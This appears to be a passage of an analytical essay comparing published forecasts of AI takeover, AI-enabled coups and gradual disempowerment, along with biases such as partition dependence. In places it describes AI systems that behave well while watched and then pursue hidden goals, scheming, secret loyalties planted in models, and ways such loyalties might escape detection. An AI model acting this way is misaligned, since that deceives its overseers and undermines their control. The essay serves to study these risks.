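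Some of those figures had to fall, because each doctor's answers summed to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues removed that constraint in a second experiment, with 52 physicians in Tel Aviv. Each read about a heart attack patient and estimated the probability of a single outcome: that he would die in hospital, leave but die within a year, live between one and ten years, or live longer than that. The four averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% although exactly one of the outcomes had to occur. All four were also above the rates in the medical literature. So people may overrate a possibility when they judge it alone, and a survey that asks separate questions about AI takeover and AI-enabled coups could get inflated answers to both, apart from any overlap between them.

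The doctors might have reasoned that nobody would ask about an outcome unless it was fairly likely. Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, partly because the Tel Aviv physicians knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes. Outside an experiment, the inference is often sensible. If researchers a forecaster respects spend a year writing about coups, their choice of topic is evidence about how likely coups are, and she is right to raise her estimate somewhat.

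People seem to think less about the alternatives when the evidence for the option under discussion is stronger. Koehler and colleagues told 115 people at Stanford one course a student had taken and asked them to judge separately how likely each of four possible subjects was to be the student's. Only seven people gave probabilities that summed to 100% or less. The sums were higher when the course fitted all four subjects well, as statistics did, than when it fitted none, as French literature did. In probability theory, evidence that favours every option equally shouldn't raise the probability of any of them. Faster AI progress might similarly raise people's answers to separate questions about takeover, coups and gradual disempowerment all at once. Part of that rise could be justified, though, because these three don't cover every possibility, and the probability of "no catastrophe" can properly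 fall.

Support theory implies that judgements should add up to 100% when there are only two options, and they did for medical students whom Redelmeier and colleagues asked about a patient's survival (78%) or death (21%) in hospital. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report cases where judgements sum to less than they should and cases where they sum to more, and extend the theory to cover both. Tversky and Koehler also found that the sum of the parts exceeds the whole by less when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking how many of 100 similar futures contain a takeover might therefore give steadier answers than asking for its probability.

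### The pull towards equal shares

A longer list can change people's estimates even if they had already thought of everything on it. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) suggests that people start by giving every option on the list the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Fox and Clemen call this starting point an ignorance prior. They call the resulting bias partition dependence because the starting point depends on how someone has divided up the possibilities.

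Wording alone can change how people divide the possibilities, even when the event is the same. People asked for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week tend to think of two options, yes or no, but people asked for the probability that the hottest day next week will be Sunday tend to think of seven. When Fox and Rottenstreich used pairs like this in 2003, 49% of the people who got the many-way wording answered with an exactly equal share, such as one in seven, compared with 19% of those who got the two-way wording. The effect remained when people had some relevant knowledge. When they read part of a recommendation letter and judged a candidate's chance of getting a job, the median was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the many-way wording.

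These studies were small. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 Americans and a plan registered in advance. They call the replication mostly successful, but the effects were weaker, and one of the probability questions and the study of real choices gave no consistent support. The evidence from the original choice study was already weak, with 23% of people taking a bet under one wording and 11% under the other, in groups of about 70.

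*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a kind of model that can give a rough idea of the size of the effect on AI forecasts. It mixes a person's evidence with a prior that treats the options as equally likely. Suppose a forecaster gives her evidence three quarters of the weight and the equal prior one quarter (both numbers are invented). Her evidence in 2021 supports 20% for takeover, 10% for other catastrophes and 70% for none. With these three options, she reports about 23% for takeover. When power grabs become a fourth option, the ratio rule lowers the evidence for takeover to 18%, and she reports just under 20%. Her estimate has fallen by between three and four points when it should have fallen by two. Her reported total risk rises from 39% to about 47%, partly because three of the four options are now catastrophes.

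Partition dependence would also pull estimates of different risks towards the same figure. It might partly explain the near-equal medians for different AI scenarios in a survey by Clarke and colleagues, though people who found the scenarios equally likely would give the same answers. Letting forecasters give a range instead of a single number probably won't remove the bias. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people who gave upper and lower limits showed it too.

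Knowledge of the subject may help more. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) found that people spread money and other choices across whatever groups the experimenters had created, but did so less when they had relevant experience. People who have spent years thinking about AI takeover ought to have a firmer estimate of it than a student has of battery failures. But the mechanics had also spent years working on cars, so experience may not be enough.

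Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities at the same level of detail. Forecasters who follow this advice have to break up both of the risks they are comparing. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch of the fault tree more important when it was presented as two branches. Someone who lists AI takeover as one item but splits coups into three routes (open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access) will tend to overrate the coups. Splitting takeover into three equally specific routes would make the comparison fairer, although the estimate of total risk might then rise again.

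## How did estimates published up to mid-2023 divide AI risk?

Most early forecasters gave a single number for AI risk and didn't divide it by cause. In 2020 Michael Aird, a researcher working with Convergence Analysis, began collecting published estimates of existential risk in a public spreadsheet. In May that year, its AI section had nine entries. Some were about AI in general and others were about superintelligent or unaligned AI, but none gave a separate figure for people using AI to seize power. Aird also warned that the estimates were unlikely to be very independent, since many of the forecasters had seen each other's numbers.

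Five estimates of AI risk from 2020 to April 2023 can be broken down at least roughly. They differ in the question asked, the period covered and the condition assumed, and one widely repeated share comes from dividing the answer to one question by the answer to a different one.

### Ord's table

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He rated "unaligned artificial intelligence" the largest single risk, at 1 in 10. He put engineered pandemics and "unforeseen anthropogenic risks" at 1 in 30 each, "other anthropogenic risks" at 1 in 50, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each.

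Unaligned AI makes up 60% of Ord's total for all existential risks, including asteroids. He gave no total for AI, so takeover's share of AI risk cannot be calculated from his table. The 60% is also approximate, because his individual risks add up to about 19% rather than his stated total of 17%, and he said that each could easily be three times higher or lower.

Ord gives no separate estimate for AI-aided tyranny. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020), his category "other anthropogenic risks" includes dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. If Ord counted an AI-powered dictatorship there, his estimate for it was at most 2%, the total for the whole category.

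Aird wasn't sure what Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for "unaligned" AI covered. "Unaligned" could also describe a system that faithfully obeys a power-hungry operator, since such a system is not aligned with the rest of humanity. Ord's book mentions deliberate misuse, and a slow slide into a future controlled by AI, as "other threats" beside its main scenario of an AI system seizing control. The estimate might have included these threats, or Ord might have left them out, either because he thought them negligible or even though he thought they mattered.

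Ord's explanation of the figure suggests a narrow reading. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he gave a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that humanity then stays in charge of its future. The 10% is the remaining 20% of that 50%. He worried because humans, unlike blackbirds and orangutans, control their destiny through their intelligence, and would be giving up that advantage. A dictator with obedient AI doesn't fit this argument well, because a human would still be in control.

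*Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from the book published in Nautilus, supports this reading. It lists oppressive surveillance among the serious concerns about AI, but then turns to "risks on the largest scale". Ord considers agents smarter than humans the most plausible source of these risks. He mentions developers who build AI to win wars, but in a passage about AI deceiving and overpowering people in general, and his worry is that such systems would be more dangerous. The 1 in 10 estimate was probably almost all AI takeover, perhaps with some gradual loss of control, since that would also leave humanity no longer in charge.

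### Five scenarios and "other"

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran the only early survey that asked specialists to divide AI risk by cause. In 2021 they sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and say how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, was the cause. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes the five roughly as follows:

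- **Superintelligence.** AI quickly goes from human level to far above it, and one or a few systems act on goals nobody has properly tested.
- **Influence-seeking.** Many AI systems behave well while that keeps them in use, then turn to their real goals when something unusual happens.
- **Pursuit of proxies.** AI systems increasingly run society, and optimise what is easy to measure, such as reported crime, instead of what people care about.
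- **War.** AI leads to a war between countries, for example because one of them fears that another is about to gain a decisive military advantage.
- **Misuse.** People use AI to do something terrible.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other". These medians add up to at most 82.5%, although the six options cover every possibility. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other".

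The gap arises because most people gave a given scenario a low probability and a few gave it a very high one. Suppose three researchers each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two. Every scenario then has a median of 10% and a mean of about 33%, so the medians add up to 30% and the means to 100%. Means are therefore the better guide to how a group divides its probability, though 33% isn't close to any of these researchers' estimates.

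The respondents' answers varied a lot. Each scenario got 70% or more from at least one person, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. It would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

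A later post on takeover scenarios counted the first three as AI takeover, with a combined mean of 49%, and gave 25% to "other" and 26% to war and misuse together. The 26% appears to be the remainder after subtracting the other two figures from 100%. If every named scenario had a mean of at least 15%, war and misuse should total about 30%. The means would then add up to slightly more than 100%, perhaps because some people's answers did. Whichever figure is right, researchers attributed between a quarter and a third of AI risk to war and misuse before the recent surge of concern about coups.

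Astral Codex Ten understood the misuse category to include human power grabs. Its examples include a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent and entrench itself forever, and billionaires who become a permanent feudal oligarchy. They also include terrorists with superweapons, so readers can't tell how much of the misuse figure was for power grabs.

The 49% for takeover also depends on which scenarios count as takeover. In the proxies scenario, which had a mean of 18%, AI systems gradually gain influence until people have lost most of their control, perhaps without going extinct. This counted as takeover in 2021, but because AI never seizes power at a single moment, many people would now call it gradual disempowerment. Reclassifying it would cut takeover's share from about half to about a third. However, some respondents described their "other" scenarios as variations on the three takeover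 scenarios, and counting those as takeover would raise the share. The post's estimate for takeover was between 50% and 75% of the total, probably closer to 50%.

Partition dependence may have contributed to the result, since takeover covered three of the six options and would get 50% if each option got an equal share. The individual answers were far from equal, so this can't be the whole explanation.

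The survey also defined "AI catastrophe" very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war that humanity could have prevented by building an aligned AGI. One of the survey's organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases, but wasn't sure that respondents had understood the question that way.

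The split gives each scenario's share of the risk but not the total. Astral Codex Ten reports that the researchers surveyed in 2021 gave a median estimate of about 10% for an AI-related catastrophe. About half of that was for takeover, or roughly 5%, though people who gave high totals may have divided them differently from everyone else. The 10% covers all five scenarios and "other", but the article ends by describing it as the chance that unaligned AI will cause human extinction, which could make readers think the researchers worried about little besides takeover.

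The researchers also said they had become less worried about the classic superintelligence scenario, with 69% lowering their estimate for it since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett suggested that this might be because people now expected other scenarios to happen first, and not because they had grown more doubtful about a sudden leap in AI capabilities. If so, this would be an early case of reallocation, but at least some of the probability may have gone to the two slower takeover scenarios. Respondents also worried slightly more about risks in their own field. Those in policy worried more about war and misuse, and those in technical work more about AI pursuing the wrong objective, with differences of around 10% versus 15%.

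### Samotsvety's "four fifths"

Future Matters, a newsletter about improving the long-term future, reported in 2022 that a group of experienced forecasters put the probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. It said that takeover accounted for roughly four fifths of the group's overall AI risk. The newsletter had originally given the share as two thirds, which is the group's 25% for takeover divided by its 38% for any AI catastrophe.

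The two percentages are estimates of different things, as the original forecast by Samotsvety (2022) shows. The group, whose members had strong records on public forecasting sites, gave a 25% chance of "misaligned AI takeover by 2100", assuming that no other catastrophe came before AI capable of planning and strategic awareness. The 38% was for an existential catastrophe of any kind from AI, with no end date, given that someone develops AGI by 2070. It was a response to a question from the FTX Foundation, a charity that had asked for forecasts on AGI.

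Eli Lifland, who collected the forecasts, pointed out the error and showed how to correct it. The group estimated an 81% chance that transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) would arrive by 2100. Assuming a takeover requires transformative AI, the chance of takeover given transformative AI is 25/81, or 31%, and 31/38 is about 82%, which is the newsletter's four fifths.

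The correction is reasonable, but it still mixes two dates and two definitions of advanced AI. The share looks too low because a takeover after 2100 would count towards the 38% but not the 25%, and because AI that arrives in the 2090s would have little time to take over before the deadline. The share could also look too high, because the question asked only about takeover, and some takeovers might leave people with a good future. The newsletter was therefore wrong to describe the answer as a probability of existential catastrophe.

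The share also depends on whose answers are used. Before joining, five of the 11 forecasters had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. These five gave takeover 14%, transformative AI 86% and any AI catastrophe 23%, and the same calculation puts takeover at 71% of the total. For the whole group, using its 73% estimate for AGI by 2100 instead of the 81% puts takeover's share at 90%. So takeover probably made up most of the group's AI risk, but "four fifths" suggests more precision than the answers allow.

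Everything else, including coups, accounted for about seven of the 38 points. Samotsvety had no separate category for power grabs, and the forecasters didn't have time to explain their reasoning. But Lifland said in a footnote that catastrophes other than misaligned takeover were "non-negligible" for him and, he guessed, for several other forecasters, though he gave most weight to takeover.

The forecasters had also studied the risk of misaligned AI gaining power much more closely than the risk of AI-enabled coups. Over several weeks they had discussed Joe Carlsmith's report on the first risk, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, section by section. No comparable report on coups existed. Carlsmith's report may have persuaded them because its arguments are good, but their forecast can't show what they would have said after reading an equally detailed case about coups.

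The Samotsvety forecasters' answers on takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Lifland removed the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds for the rest. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, he said his own estimate was 35% but could end up anywhere between 10% and 90% after more thought. One reader there asked why the forecasting site Metaculus had a figure of only 2% to 2.5%. Lifland replied that he gave Metaculus little weight because it rewards people for answering many questions quickly, and because he doubted that even a fifth of its AI forecasters had done reading equivalent to Carlsmith's report. He also warned against reading too much precision into Samotsvety's numbers.

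### Christiano and a reply

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, published one of the most detailed early breakdowns. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He divided it like this:

- **AI takeover: 22%.** This is 15% for a takeover by AI that humans build, and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that this AI builds.
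- **Most people die for other reasons: 9%.** His examples were more destructive wars and terrorism.
- **Some other irreversible failure: 15%.** Humanity might drive itself crazy, create a permanent dystopia or make unwise commitments.

Takeover is 48% of the total. Christiano also gave a 20% chance that most people would die within the ten years, which the categories above already include. Eleven of those 20 points come from takeover and are part of the 22%, and the other nine are the 9% for other deaths.

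His 22% covers the period after powerful AI arrives, so it doesn't factor in the probability that such AI gets built by a given year. It therefore isn't directly comparable with Samotsvety's 25% by 2100, which would be lower if powerful AI took longer to arrive. His estimate does account for people's efforts to prevent a takeover. Without any such effort, he would have put the probability of takeover by AI that humans build at around 50% instead of 15%.

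The list does not mention power grabs, but it does include a permanent dystopia, so at least some power grabs must fall in the last category. Christiano's 2023 estimate therefore already allowed up to 15 percentage points for them, though that figure also covered the other ways humanity might ruin its future. If he had later listed power grabs separately at 10%, he could have taken all 10 points from this category and left takeover at 22%.

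Even then, he might not have counted every power grab. One reader described a dictatorship in which AI keeps a single immortal human in power. The reader thought this was neither a good future nor an irreversibly bad one, since the long-run future might still be excellent even after a thousand years of the dictator's rule. The reader thought an oligarchy stabilised by AI was far more likely. A forecaster who agreed could think power grabs very likely and still leave most of them out of a total for irreversible failures.

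Another reader was surprised that Christiano rated the danger of people "going crazy" as roughly comparable to takeover. The reader wrote that working on this danger might be a great opportunity, if anything useful could be done, because it was much more neglected than takeover. Davidson made much the same argument for work on coups two years later.

Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build was related to his job, and he had thought about the rest only a bit in passing. It therefore matters little whether takeover was slightly more or slightly less than half of his total, but he clearly gave a lot of weight to other failures.

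Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied with a quick sketch of his own views. He gave all bad outcomes 31%, including 24% for takeover, and a good outcome 36%. The remaining 33% was for outcomes that fit none of his categories very well.

His figures follow from three judgements. After setting aside the 33%, he gave a tenth of the remaining 67% to catastrophes from misuse, which is about seven points and leaves 60. He thought there was a 60% chance that alignment would be solved before AI could take over the world. That left a 40% chance that it would not be, and 40% of 60 points is 24.

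Takeover makes up 77% of the probability Ngo gave to bad outcomes he could name. He gave another 33% to outcomes he couldn't describe, and didn't say how much of that would be bad. If all of it were, it would be his largest risk category, and takeover would account for 24 of 64 percentage points, or 38%. He mentioned weapons as his reason for worrying about misuse but didn't mention coups, which he could have counted under misuse, in the 33%, or in neither.

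Ngo thought he differed from Christiano mainly in doubting that a catastrophe would happen without a takeover, because he considered the world very robust. Christiano replied that it was reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures, and Ngo agreed. Ngo noticed that many of his numbers were close to Christiano's and guessed that this mostly showed how little such numbers mean. He had just read Christiano's numbers, so the two estimates are hardly independent.

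### How much of the early risk was takeover?

| Estimate | Horizon and condition | Categories besides takeover | Takeover (level) | Takeover (share) | Where power grabs probably went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | Next 100 years | No other AI category; all other existential risks listed separately | 10% | 60% of all existential risk | "Other anthropogenic risks" (2%) |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) | No date; shares assume an AI catastrophe | War, misuse, "other" | About 5%, using a 10% total | 49% | Misuse |
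| Samotsvety (2022) | By 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | None named | 25% | About 80%, from two questions | The remainder (about 7 points) |
| Christiano (2023) | Within about 10 years of powerful AI | Deaths from other causes (9%), other failures (15%) | 22% | 48% | Other failures |
| Ngo (2023) | None stated | Misuse (7%), fits no category (33%) | 24% | 77% of named risks | Misuse, or the 33% |

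Takeover was the largest named cause of AI risk in all five estimates, if the survey's three scenarios count as one. But it was clearly more than half of AI risk only for Samotsvety, and for Ngo if his unclassified 33% is left out, so the common belief that early forecasters attributed most AI risk to takeover is only partly right. In the survey, which had far more respondents than the other estimates, takeover was about half of AI risk even on a broad definition. Ord's 60% doesn't show takeover's share of AI risk, because he was comparing AI with pandemics and asteroids.

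Takeover made up a smaller share of AI risk when forecasters spelled out the alternatives. The survey listed war and misuse, Christiano listed several ways to fail without a takeover, and both put takeover at about half of the risk. Samotsvety's takeover question listed no alternatives, and takeover's share was about four fifths. Support theory would predict this difference, but different people were answering different questions, and they may have disagreed about the risks themselves. The same people would have to answer both versions to show whether the wording mattered.

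None of the five gave power grabs a separate figure, so nobody can measure how much estimates of that risk have risen since. The table does show how much room there was for power grabs outside takeover. A forecaster with Christiano's numbers could have given them 10% without changing the takeover estimate or raising the total. A forecaster with Samotsvety's numbers had only seven percentage points outside takeover, so giving power grabs 10% would have meant lowering the takeover estimate or raising the total.

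## How do estimates published since mid-2023 divide AI risk?

Most people who give odds on an AI catastrophe still give a single number. Axios' September 2026 explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for their best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some insiders mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Such a number doesn't show how much of the risk comes from AI takeover, or whether it includes human dictators.

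Since mid-2023, at least two people have given separate figures for AI takeover and for one of the newer risks: Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the coup report, and a commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper about gradual disempowerment. Both put takeover at about 10%, less than half the figures that Samotsvety, Christiano and Ngo gave in 2022 and 2023. But neither of them gave any of the older estimates, and a third person, writing in 2026, put takeover at 35%.

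### Davidson's estimate for coups

About three months after the report came out, Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years was 10%, and said he was thinking of the United States. He was speaking on a July podcast episode, the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, which republished the conversation with a transcript, also includes his guess of around 2% based on existing political trends, ignoring AI.

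Davidson thinks AI makes a coup in the United States about five times as likely, for two reasons. He expects AI to improve quickly, and he thinks little currently constrains the people best placed to misuse it, since the country barely regulates AI companies and is doing a poor job of constraining its president.

It isn't obvious how much of the 10% belongs in an estimate of AI risk. If the 10% includes coups that would have happened without AI, AI adds only eight percentage points. But AI could make those coups much worse, because a dictator who no longer needs human soldiers and officials is harder to remove. Someone who cares mainly about permanent loss of freedom might therefore count all ten.

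When Docker then asked about the next five years, Davidson said that was tough and didn't give a number. At a constant rate, 10% over 30 years is about 1.7% over five, but a constant rate doesn't fit what he described well. He said he wouldn't see a five-year risk at all if AI systems weren't likely to speed up AI research. But he couldn't rule out that AI research is automated within three years, a few people control superintelligent AI a year later, and a coup follows a year after that. His five-year figure would depend heavily on how likely he thought that sequence was.

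### The same figure for takeover

In August 2025, Daniel Filan asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of Filan's AI safety research podcast AXRP. Davidson said 10% if he had to pick a number, which he called "very made up", and added that his rough probability for AI takeover was about the same.

When Filan asked why the number was 10%, Davidson said he thought it likely that very few companies would develop superintelligent AI, that the government could gain a lot of control over it if it tried, and that the heads of these companies would want somewhat more power for themselves. He was less sure that a senior executive would do something as extreme as installing a secret loyalty, or that the world would still allow it by the time it became possible. He also doubted that it would work, since the loyalty has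 to get into the army's weapons and the executive has to be confident that the AI isn't secretly misaligned. He suggested treating this as two steps with a 40% chance each.

Two 40% steps multiply to 16%, which he treated as in the same rough range as 10%. He then noticed that a coup could come from either a company or the head of state, and said that maybe he should add the two routes. Assuming the routes are independent, the total would be close to 20% if each had a 10% chance, and about 29% if each had a 16% chance. His reasoning therefore fits anything from 10% to nearly 30%, and most of that range is above the number he gave.

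Davidson didn't say how much of the risk came from each route, but he saw considerations on both sides. A company has exclusive access to its own AI by default, whereas a president would have to intervene in the AI's development to get it. But the company would have to keep the AI's loyalty secret. Someone could discover it five years later by running a new test on a stored copy of the model, and the plotters can't know in advance which tests people will invent. A president could openly order the army's AI systems to obey him and claim the authority to do so. The company would also have to extend its control to hundreds of specialised military systems, which the armed forces would be checking for this kind of tampering. The need for secrecy seems to me the largest of these considerations, though a company that already had superintelligent AI could ask it how to get round the problem.

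The 10% coup figure covers one country, while the 10% takeover figure presumably covers the world, so the two are not directly comparable. Davidson thought China and Russia were at very large risk of an AI-enabled coup by their own leaders, who already have most of the power they would need. He said that in China such a coup might amount to cementing the existing system. A worldwide figure for coups would therefore be higher than 10%, perhaps much higher.

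Whether those other coups belong in an estimate of existential risk depends on what the estimate is meant to measure. Davidson distinguished two views. On a humanitarian view, a permanent dictatorship anywhere is awful for the people who live there. On the other, all that matters is who controls the long-term future, including space, so a coup in a weak country matters much less. A coup in the United States matters on both views, because he thought an American dictator would be more likely than a democratic government to try to dominate everyone else. His figure for the United States is probably the closest he has given to one for a global power grab, though the two are not the same.

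The two risks also affect each other. Filan objected that a company able to give its AI a secret loyalty should worry that the AI already has secret goals of its own. A chief executive who was 95% sure of the AI's loyalty would still be taking a 1 in 20 chance of hastening an AI takeover, and would have to give up a comfortable life to do it. Davidson wasn't convinced, partly because he expected secret loyalties to become feasible before scheming. He also expected companies to deploy their AI widely despite some risk of misalignment, so adding a loyalty might not increase that risk much. But he accepted that a plotter might have to deploy the AI in the army faster than rivals did, and that worry about misalignment could hold a company back. So a forecaster who comes to think company leaders take misalignment seriously has a reason to lower both estimates.

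If both of Davidson's figures covered the same period and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 19%, and AI takeover would make up half of the total. If he added up the two routes and gave coups 20%, takeover's share would fall to a third even if his view of AI takeover stayed the same. He gave no figures for war or engineered pandemics, and including them would lower the share further.

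### 40%, 20% and 10%

The other person to give figures for both risks was the commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper. They put the chance of "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment, or extreme power concentration and loss of democracy, at around 40%. They considered this much more likely than scheming (20%) leading to direct takeover (10% after mitigation such as control). "Control" means measures, such as monitoring, that stop a misaligned AI from doing serious harm.

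The total risk is about 50%, the sum of the 40% and the 10%, or less if those two overlap. The 20% isn't added because it already includes the 10%, which is the part that remains after people have tried to prevent a takeover. If the total is 50%, takeover is a fifth of it. Mistakenly counting scheming as a third kind of catastrophe would raise the total to 70% and could put takeover's share anywhere from 14% to 43%, depending on which figures are treated as takeover.

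The commenter's 20% may not be fully independent either, because it came in a reply to someone who had suggested, with a question mark, a 20% chance of scheming in AI systems able to replace humans. Neither gave a date.

The 40% poses another difficulty because it combines futures in which a few people hold nearly all power with futures in which no human does. The person the commenter was replying to thought the process in the paper would probably leave a few people with nearly all power. They asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why politicians couldn't win elections by campaigning against whatever was making everyone poor. The commenter answered that knowing about a problem often isn't enough to solve it. They said governments do too little about climate change despite detailed scientific warnings, and AI companies carry on despite knowing the risks because they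 expect competitors to do the same. They added that AI systems wouldn't need legal rights to gain influence, since an AI could act through a human willing to lend it a bank account and a legal identity.

That last example is close to the human figurehead, and it makes the commenter's 10% hard to compare with older figures for takeover. The 2021 survey counted a gradual loss of control to AI as takeover, but the commenter's phrase "direct takeover" seems to leave it out. If half of the commenter's 40% is for futures in which AI systems end up in charge, takeover by the 2021 definition would make up 30 points out of 50, or 60%. That is higher than the survey's 49%, although takeover's share is only 20% in the commenter's stated figures.

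### Where gradual disempowerment belongs

Other writers doubt that gradual disempowerment needs a large estimate of its own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that the paper's most convincing scenarios either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans. All humans could still lose power after alignment is solved, but the notes give a rough guess that this is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Davidson's estimate gives each of those two risks 10%, which would put this one at about 1%.

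The argument starts from the claim that if AI does all the work, humans lose their wages, but those who own capital still receive the income from it. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax them. Rich humans would still decide which culture sells, even if AI produced all of it. On this account, most people could lose nearly everything, but the owners and rulers wouldn't. There would be perhaps a few dozen of them, running the leading companies and states, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. They would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose their position to competition.

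The commenter's climate example is a fair reply for the public as a whole, since billions of people have to coordinate to cut emissions. It works less well against an agreement among a few dozen people who all stand to lose everything. But just a few more frontier companies and a few more countries with advanced AI would make that agreement much harder. The notes sketch a version with about 20 frontier companies and several competing blocs, in which customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term danger. The AI systems in that version are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. The notes describe it as more plausible than expected, but suggest that this halfway state may not last, because people would be using millions of AI systems to work on alignment the whole time.

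Because of this disagreement, two people could assign the same probability to every future and still publish very different figures for "gradual disempowerment", if one used the name for a process and the other for an outcome. The commenter's 40%, for example, could consist of about 36 points for power concentration and four for the disempowerment of all humans, roughly the ratio in the notes.

*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* raises a similar problem. AI takeover and gradual disempowerment could each leave power with a few actors, or with many actors, none of them human. Timing doesn't separate the categories well either, since a deliberate power grab could take years, and very persuasive AI could disempower most people quickly without anyone planning it. A survey that listed takeover, gradual disempowerment and power concentration as three options would mix causes with outcomes,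 and respondents could reasonably put the same future under two of them.

Even specialists have been reluctant to divide the risk. In *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, the post announcing her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar wrote that she wished people better understood the relative importance of power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the "intelligence curse", the idea that states and companies stop investing in people once AI does their work. She also wrote that people who worry mainly about deliberate power grabs disagree about whether the head of an AI company or a head of state is the bigger threat, a split Davidson didn't put numbers on.

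Some people give a large figure for the new category and no figure for the old one. *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* puts more than 50% on stable autocracy being the "default attractor" of the current trajectory, or roughly where things end up if nobody changes course. The post relies on a simulation in which the time for effective intervention runs out around 2027. Its estimate is hard to compare with Davidson's 10% because it concerns what happens by default, and the chance that autocracy actually arrives could be lower if people respond. It also isn't limited to coups, since a society could slide into autocracy legally. Without a figure for takeover, we can't convert the title's comparison with alignment into a share of AI risk.

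### A high takeover figure from 2026

In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He gave the figure in a comment under the results of a February survey in which most respondents wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeovers. He therefore presumably knew of the newer concern about power grabs, but he gave no figure for them.

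Shlegeris's 35% is higher relative to the older estimates than it looks, because it covers only the ten years to 2036. Samotsvety's 25% covered the period to 2100, and Shlegeris's estimate for that longer period would have to be at least 35%. Christiano's 22% assumed that powerful AI had already arrived, whereas Shlegeris's 35% includes the chance that nobody builds it within the ten years. If Shlegeris gave such AI a hypothetical 70% chance of arriving in that time, and takeover required it, his chance of takeover given its arrival would be 50%.

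Shlegeris was asked about extinction, and he answered that takeover was the main reason he expected massive numbers of deaths in the coming decade. His answer is little evidence of how he ranks takeover against coups, because coups could be quite likely without adding much to the deaths he expects. His 35% also leaves up to 65 points for everything else, easily enough for a 10% or 20% risk of a human power grab.

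Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, about what would follow a takeover. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, and have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. Combined with Shlegeris's 35% estimate for a takeover in the next decade, this implies about a 9% chance that a takeover in that period eventually causes extinction.

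Greenblatt's definition of takeover is unusually clear about how it differs from a human power grab. The AI systems have to gain effectively all power while seriously violating their developer's intentions, and no other group of humans can be controlling them. A coup with obedient AI therefore doesn't count, and neither does one with secretly loyal AI, because the plotter controls it. The definition also excludes cases where AI systems acquire their power by paying or trading with humans and mostly keep their side of the deal, which would rule out some versions of gradual disempowerment. Shlegeris didn't say whether he used the same definition, but if he did, his 35% can't include human power grabs.

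### The new estimates beside the old ones

| Estimate | Horizon and condition | Newer category (level) | Takeover (level) | Takeover (share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Future of Life Institute (July 2025) | Next 30 years, United States | AI-enabled coup: about 10% | Not given | – |
| Davidson, AXRP (August 2025) | No date; coup in the United States | AI-enabled coup: about 10% | About 10% | Half of the two risks |
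| Commenter on Kulveit and colleagues (2025 or later) | No date; takeover after mitigation | Gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration: about 40% | About 10% | A fifth of the two risks |
| *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* | No date; alignment solved | Disempowerment of all humans: a tenth as likely as the other main risks | Not given | – |
| *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* | Current trajectory | Stable autocracy: over 50% | Not given | – |
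| Shlegeris (2026) | Next 10 years | Not given | About 35% | – |

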